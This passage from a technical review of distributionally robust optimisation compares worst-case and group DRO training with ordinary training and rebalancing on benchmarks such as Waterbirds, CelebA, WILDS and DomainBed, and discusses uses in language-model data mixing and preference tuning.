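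The experiment used rainfall maps with 80 × 80 cells and a model that predicted average rainfall in 16 blocks six hours later. The limits on movement were set so that the unrestricted adversary doubled the model's average loss. With suitable patterns, an adversary restricted to 16 of the 6,400 possible directions caused the same loss. Under one type of limit, this restriction reduced the computation time from 67 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

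The choice of patterns mattered greatly. The same number of patterns, chosen as the directions in which past maps varied most, missed 94.3% of the increase in risk under a limit that treated neighbouring cells as correlated, and 24.4% under a Wasserstein limit. A model can be sensitive to changes that were small in past data, so a family based on past variation may leave out the changes that most increase the model's risk.

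The 16 directions that preserved the full worst case depend on the model and the limit, and they may not correspond to weather that could occur. If the unrestricted family was too pessimistic, the restricted one is just as pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues show how to measure the risk a restriction excludes, but the user still has to decide whether the excluded changes are realistic.

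## Do models trained this way do better under real shifts?

Worst-case training often raises accuracy on small groups in the training data, but it rarely helps on a new source, such as a hospital that supplied no training examples. Rebalancing the groups and tuning ordinary training well can achieve much of the same gain. The most detailed experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used image classifiers and small language models, so they are dated compared with the large models of 2026.

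### Typewritten digits among handwritten ones

Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise digits in 60,000 images. For each digit, they replaced up to 600 handwritten images with typewritten ones, so the typewritten share ranged from 0% to 10%. The training data did not record which images were typewritten. A small neural network turned each image into 4,509 features. They fitted linear classifiers to these features, some by ordinary training and others by minimising the worst-case log loss over a chi-square ball of radius 50.

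They then tested both classifiers on typewritten digits alone. A chi-square ball contains the distribution of a group that makes up a share a of the data if (1 − a)/(2a) is at most the radius. For a radius of 50, the share must be at least 1/101, or just under 1%. The table shows test errors as percentages.

| Typewritten share in training | Test shift inside the ball? | All typewritten digits, ordinary training | All typewritten digits, worst-case training | Digit 6, ordinary training | Digit 6, worst-case training |
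|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 17.35 | 16.78 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | No | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 0.17% | No | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.69 | 12.80 |
| 1% | Yes | 6.01 | 5.18 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 1.67% | Yes | 5.07 | 3.82 | 6.59 | 5.91 |
| 10% | Yes | 2.10 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

When 10% of the training images were typewritten, worst-case training reduced the error on typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When none of the training images were typewritten, the gain was small and the error on digit 6 rose by almost three percentage points. The guarantee did not apply in that case, because reweighting handwritten images cannot produce typewritten ones.

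Worst-case training also reduced the error at typewritten shares of 0.1% and 0.17%, where the test shift was outside the ball, so it can help even when its guarantee does not apply. But adding data helped more than changing the objective. Raising the typewritten share from 0.1% to 1% halved the error of ordinary training, while switching to worst-case training at 0.1% reduced it by only about a seventh.

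Duchi and Namkoong say the effects were not always strong, and suspect that typewritten digits differ from the worst case the method is designed for. When Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment, most of the gain was in log loss. They expect larger benefits when the data contain distinct subgroups and users need accurate probabilities as well as correct labels.

Two other experiments by Duchi and Namkoong measured performance on difficult cases without changing the test distribution. In the first, linear models predicted violent crime rates from 122 facts about each community. Across 50 random splits of the data, worst-case training gave median errors similar to or slightly higher than those of ordinary regularised regression, but much smaller errors on the hardest communities.

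In the second, classifiers sorted photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, and a prediction counted as correct if the true breed was among the top five guesses. Worst-case training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%, so it did not simply trade average performance for worst-case performance. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that the worst-case objective also acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

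### Networks that fit all their training data

A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group, so the worst-case objective has almost nothing left to improve. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem using group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which takes a list of groups and minimises the highest average loss of any group. During training, the method raises the weight of groups with high losses, much like the adversary in the Hedge game, and scales each example's gradient by its group's weight. Group DRO adds less than 5% to the training time.

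They used three data sets:

- Waterbirds is the set of bird photographs described earlier, with 56 images in the smallest group.
- CelebA is the set of face photographs described earlier. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so the groups combine the correct answer with the presence of such words.

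The test cases came from the same groups as the training data, so the test shifts were inside the family. The table gives test accuracies in per cent under three training regimes. The strong penalty on large parameters was 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and early stopping ended training after a few passes over the data.

| Regime and data set | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
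|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard, CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty, Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty, CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
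| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under the standard regime, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Once regularisation prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training and group DRO produced different networks. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network from ordinary training correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while the group DRO network correctly classified 97.5%.

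Some of these gaps exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the same regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the smallest groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. It lowered average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

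Part of the Waterbirds gain came from a correction for overfitting. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the network has to fit the small group more closely. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

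### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that the weights sometimes have no effect on the final model. ERM is empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. The simplest case in the paper is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs.

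Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change lies in the space those inputs span. Only one such change fits all the labels, and the weights on the examples affect only the path training takes to reach it. For example, a model with three parameters starts at (0, 0, 0) and must output 1 on the input (1, 0, 0) and −1 on the input (0, 1, 0). Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the model fit it sooner, but training still ends at (1, −1, 0).

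The theorem covers group DRO and other methods that change the weights during training, if every example's weight settles at a positive value and the training steps are small enough. A similar result holds for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Weak regularisation does not avoid the problem, because regularisation changes the final model substantially only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

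These are idealised networks that train for an unlimited time. In a real training run, the weights can still matter. On Waterbirds, under the standard regime, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, although both networks fitted the training images perfectly.

### Better tuning and simple rebalancing

The advantage of group DRO shrinks when the baseline is stronger. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues trained each method with 50 combinations of settings, five times per combination. They chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table compares worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

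| Data set | Ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling, Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | – | – | 61.3 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

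On Waterbirds, group DRO's gain over ordinary training fell from 27.7 points to 1.6. The wider search over settings probably explains most of the difference. Subsampling did about as well as group DRO using only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Averaged over the four data sets, ordinary training reached 73.5%, subsampling 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than group DRO.

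The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every rebalancing method by at least eight points. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that giving the groups equal weight did not help there. Equal weighting makes sense if the smallest groups need the most emphasis, but some small groups may be easy to fit. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights according to each group's loss.

All these results depend on knowing the groups in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, the mean worst-group accuracy fell to 57.9% for ordinary training, 68.4% for subsampling and 65.6% for group DRO. Using group labels to select models therefore raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by about 15 points, while switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised it by 7 points when both used those labels for selection.

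A larger study, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared 20 methods on 12 data sets, using more than 10,000 trained models. The methods improved accuracy on small groups under some types of shift but not others. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct predictions among the cases assigned to any one class. A hospital that judged a classifier only by its worst-group accuracy could miss an increase in false alarms.

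### Training without a list of groups

If nobody has recorded the groups, the user can train against all large subpopulations or a chi-square ball. These families are much larger, and training against them lowered average accuracy more in Zhai and colleagues' experiments on discarding outliers. On CelebA, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only two points on the same images, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and groups.

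On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, CVaR training lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 89.1% without improving the worst group. It was also unstable on CelebA, where the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes over the data was 21.5 points, compared with 8.6 for ordinary training, so the result depended heavily on when training stopped.

Without discarding, the best CVaR level on CelebA was 10%, far above the smallest group's share of the data. The family therefore did not include the distribution of that group alone, so the CVaR guarantee did not cover it.

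### Hospitals, cameras and drawings that are new at test time

Shift benchmarks often test models on a source that supplied no training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten data sets with shifts from real applications, compared ordinary training with group DRO and two methods that encourage a network to treat all sources alike. For group DRO, the family consisted of mixtures of the training sources or groups. A new source lies outside this family unless its cases resemble such a mixture.

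| Data set | Test shift | Inside the family? | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Groups present in training | Yes | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | New hospital | No | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, F1 score | New wildlife cameras | No | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | Wheat fields in a new region | No | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Py150, accuracy | New code repositories | No | 67.9 | 65.9 |

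Group DRO clearly beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, and much of that gain could come from sampling minority groups more often. The other two methods gained about ten points there because their implementation happened to do the same. On Camelyon17, results varied more between repeated runs than between methods.

Data from the new source helped much more. On GlobalWheat, ordinary training reached 63.3% when the training data included images from the test region and 49.6% without them. A single model could therefore do well in both regions, but training with the worst-case objective on the original data did not produce one.

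Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and reached a similar conclusion. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image data sets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each network is trained on all but one of a data set's sources and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 65.5% for group DRO and 67.2% for the best of the nine methods.

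Most of group DRO's shortfall came from one data set, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against the baseline's 41.2%. On the other six, it was 0.4 points behind on average. The baseline was also stronger than in earlier studies, with a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result does not refute earlier work, because other methods might also improve with similar tuning. They also question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons. Choosing settings with data from the test source raised the average by about two points, so better model selection might help. The *WILDS* paper adds that the methods it tested were mostly designed for other problems, and that data sets with many more sources might allow better methods.

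Another reply is that the problem lies in how robust methods are trained. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a robustness penalty to the average loss can make the model fit its training data worse, which hurts performance on familiar and new sources alike. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that ordinary training could have reached, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. This could help when many models fit the training data equally well. But when no single model does well on every source, reducing the loss on the worst source requires a higher average loss.

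### Language models

Researchers have also applied worst-case objectives to several stages of language-model training. The earliest is pretraining, where developers must decide how much text to take from each source. DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and colleagues, trains a small model with group DRO and uses the resulting source weights to train the large one. Training minimizes the small model's largest excess loss on any source, relative to a reference model. This objective is close to the regret criterion, and it prevents a source from getting a large weight merely because its text is hard to predict.

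The family consists of mixtures of the listed sources, but developers usually want good results on tasks such as answering questions, which may not resemble any of these mixtures. If they don't, a low worst-case excess loss on the sources doesn't guarantee good results on those tasks.

Noisy losses can also make the weights fluctuate widely when the model sees each text only once, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). The learner may have to process a large part of the data before the weights settle, which takes a lot of compute. *TiKMiX* (2025) looks for the mixture with the largest total benefit across validation tasks instead of optimizing for the worst case, with additional terms that favour balanced gains and a diverse mixture.

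Later stages use other groups:

- *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty and trains for the worst difficulty level. An exam with a larger share of hard problems lies inside this family if the problems at each level resemble those in training. An exam on a new subject may not.
- *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they mention topics such as gender or religion, and aims to reduce bias. Its family covers changes in how common these topics are, but not new forms of bias within a topic.
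- *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the mix of subjects while one model learns from several others. It combines group DRO with robust statistics because noisy training signals make the usual weights unstable.

The last of these papers also lists preference tuning among the uses of group DRO. In preference tuning, a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, often through a reward model that predicts those choices. Groups of people can disagree about the same pair, as the two hospitals with opposite conventions did about scans. If two groups make opposite choices on 20% of the pairs, a reward model whose input doesn't identify the group has an error of at least 10% for one of them. Group DRO can divide this error more evenly between the groups but cannot remove it.

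The older benchmarks suggest comparing these methods with equally well-tuned rebalancing and reporting results for each group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves guarantees for a new method of updating group weights when the model is a single neuron, but leaves open whether the method can compete with current ways of weighting pretraining data.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorems bound the largest error in a family of distributions, and this bound can be far above the error under any shift that occurs. In the digits experiment, if the classifier trained for the worst case had an error of 0.5% on the training mixture, the chi-square map with radius 50 would give a worst-case error of 71%. But the measured error on typewritten digits was 0.61% when 10% of the training images were typewritten.

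The worst-case 0–1 error would also have predicted the gain on typewritten digits poorly, because it ranks classifiers by their error on the training mixture. When 10% of that mixture is typewritten, the gain on typewritten digits and the loss on handwritten ones nearly cancel out in the average error, even though one classifier made more than three times as many errors on typewritten digits as the other.

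The sample-size theorems do not explain the gains for large networks either. Their bounds grow with VC dimension, so they guarantee nothing for a network with millions of parameters when the smallest group has only 56 training images. The evidence that such a network does well on new images from that group comes from test data.

Even when the guarantee holds, group DRO can do worse than ordinary training on some distributions in the family. The training distribution is in the family because it is a mixture of the groups, and group DRO did worse on it in all three tuned comparisons by Sagawa and colleagues. Suppose we replace a share s of the test cases with cases from the group on which ordinary training does worst. On Waterbirds, ordinary training then has an error of 3.0 + 33.3s per cent and group DRO has an error of at most 6.5 + 2.1s per cent, so group DRO is certain to have the lower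 error once s exceeds about 11%. The corresponding threshold is 5% for CelebA and 11% for MultiNLI. Below these thresholds, ordinary training may still have the lower error.
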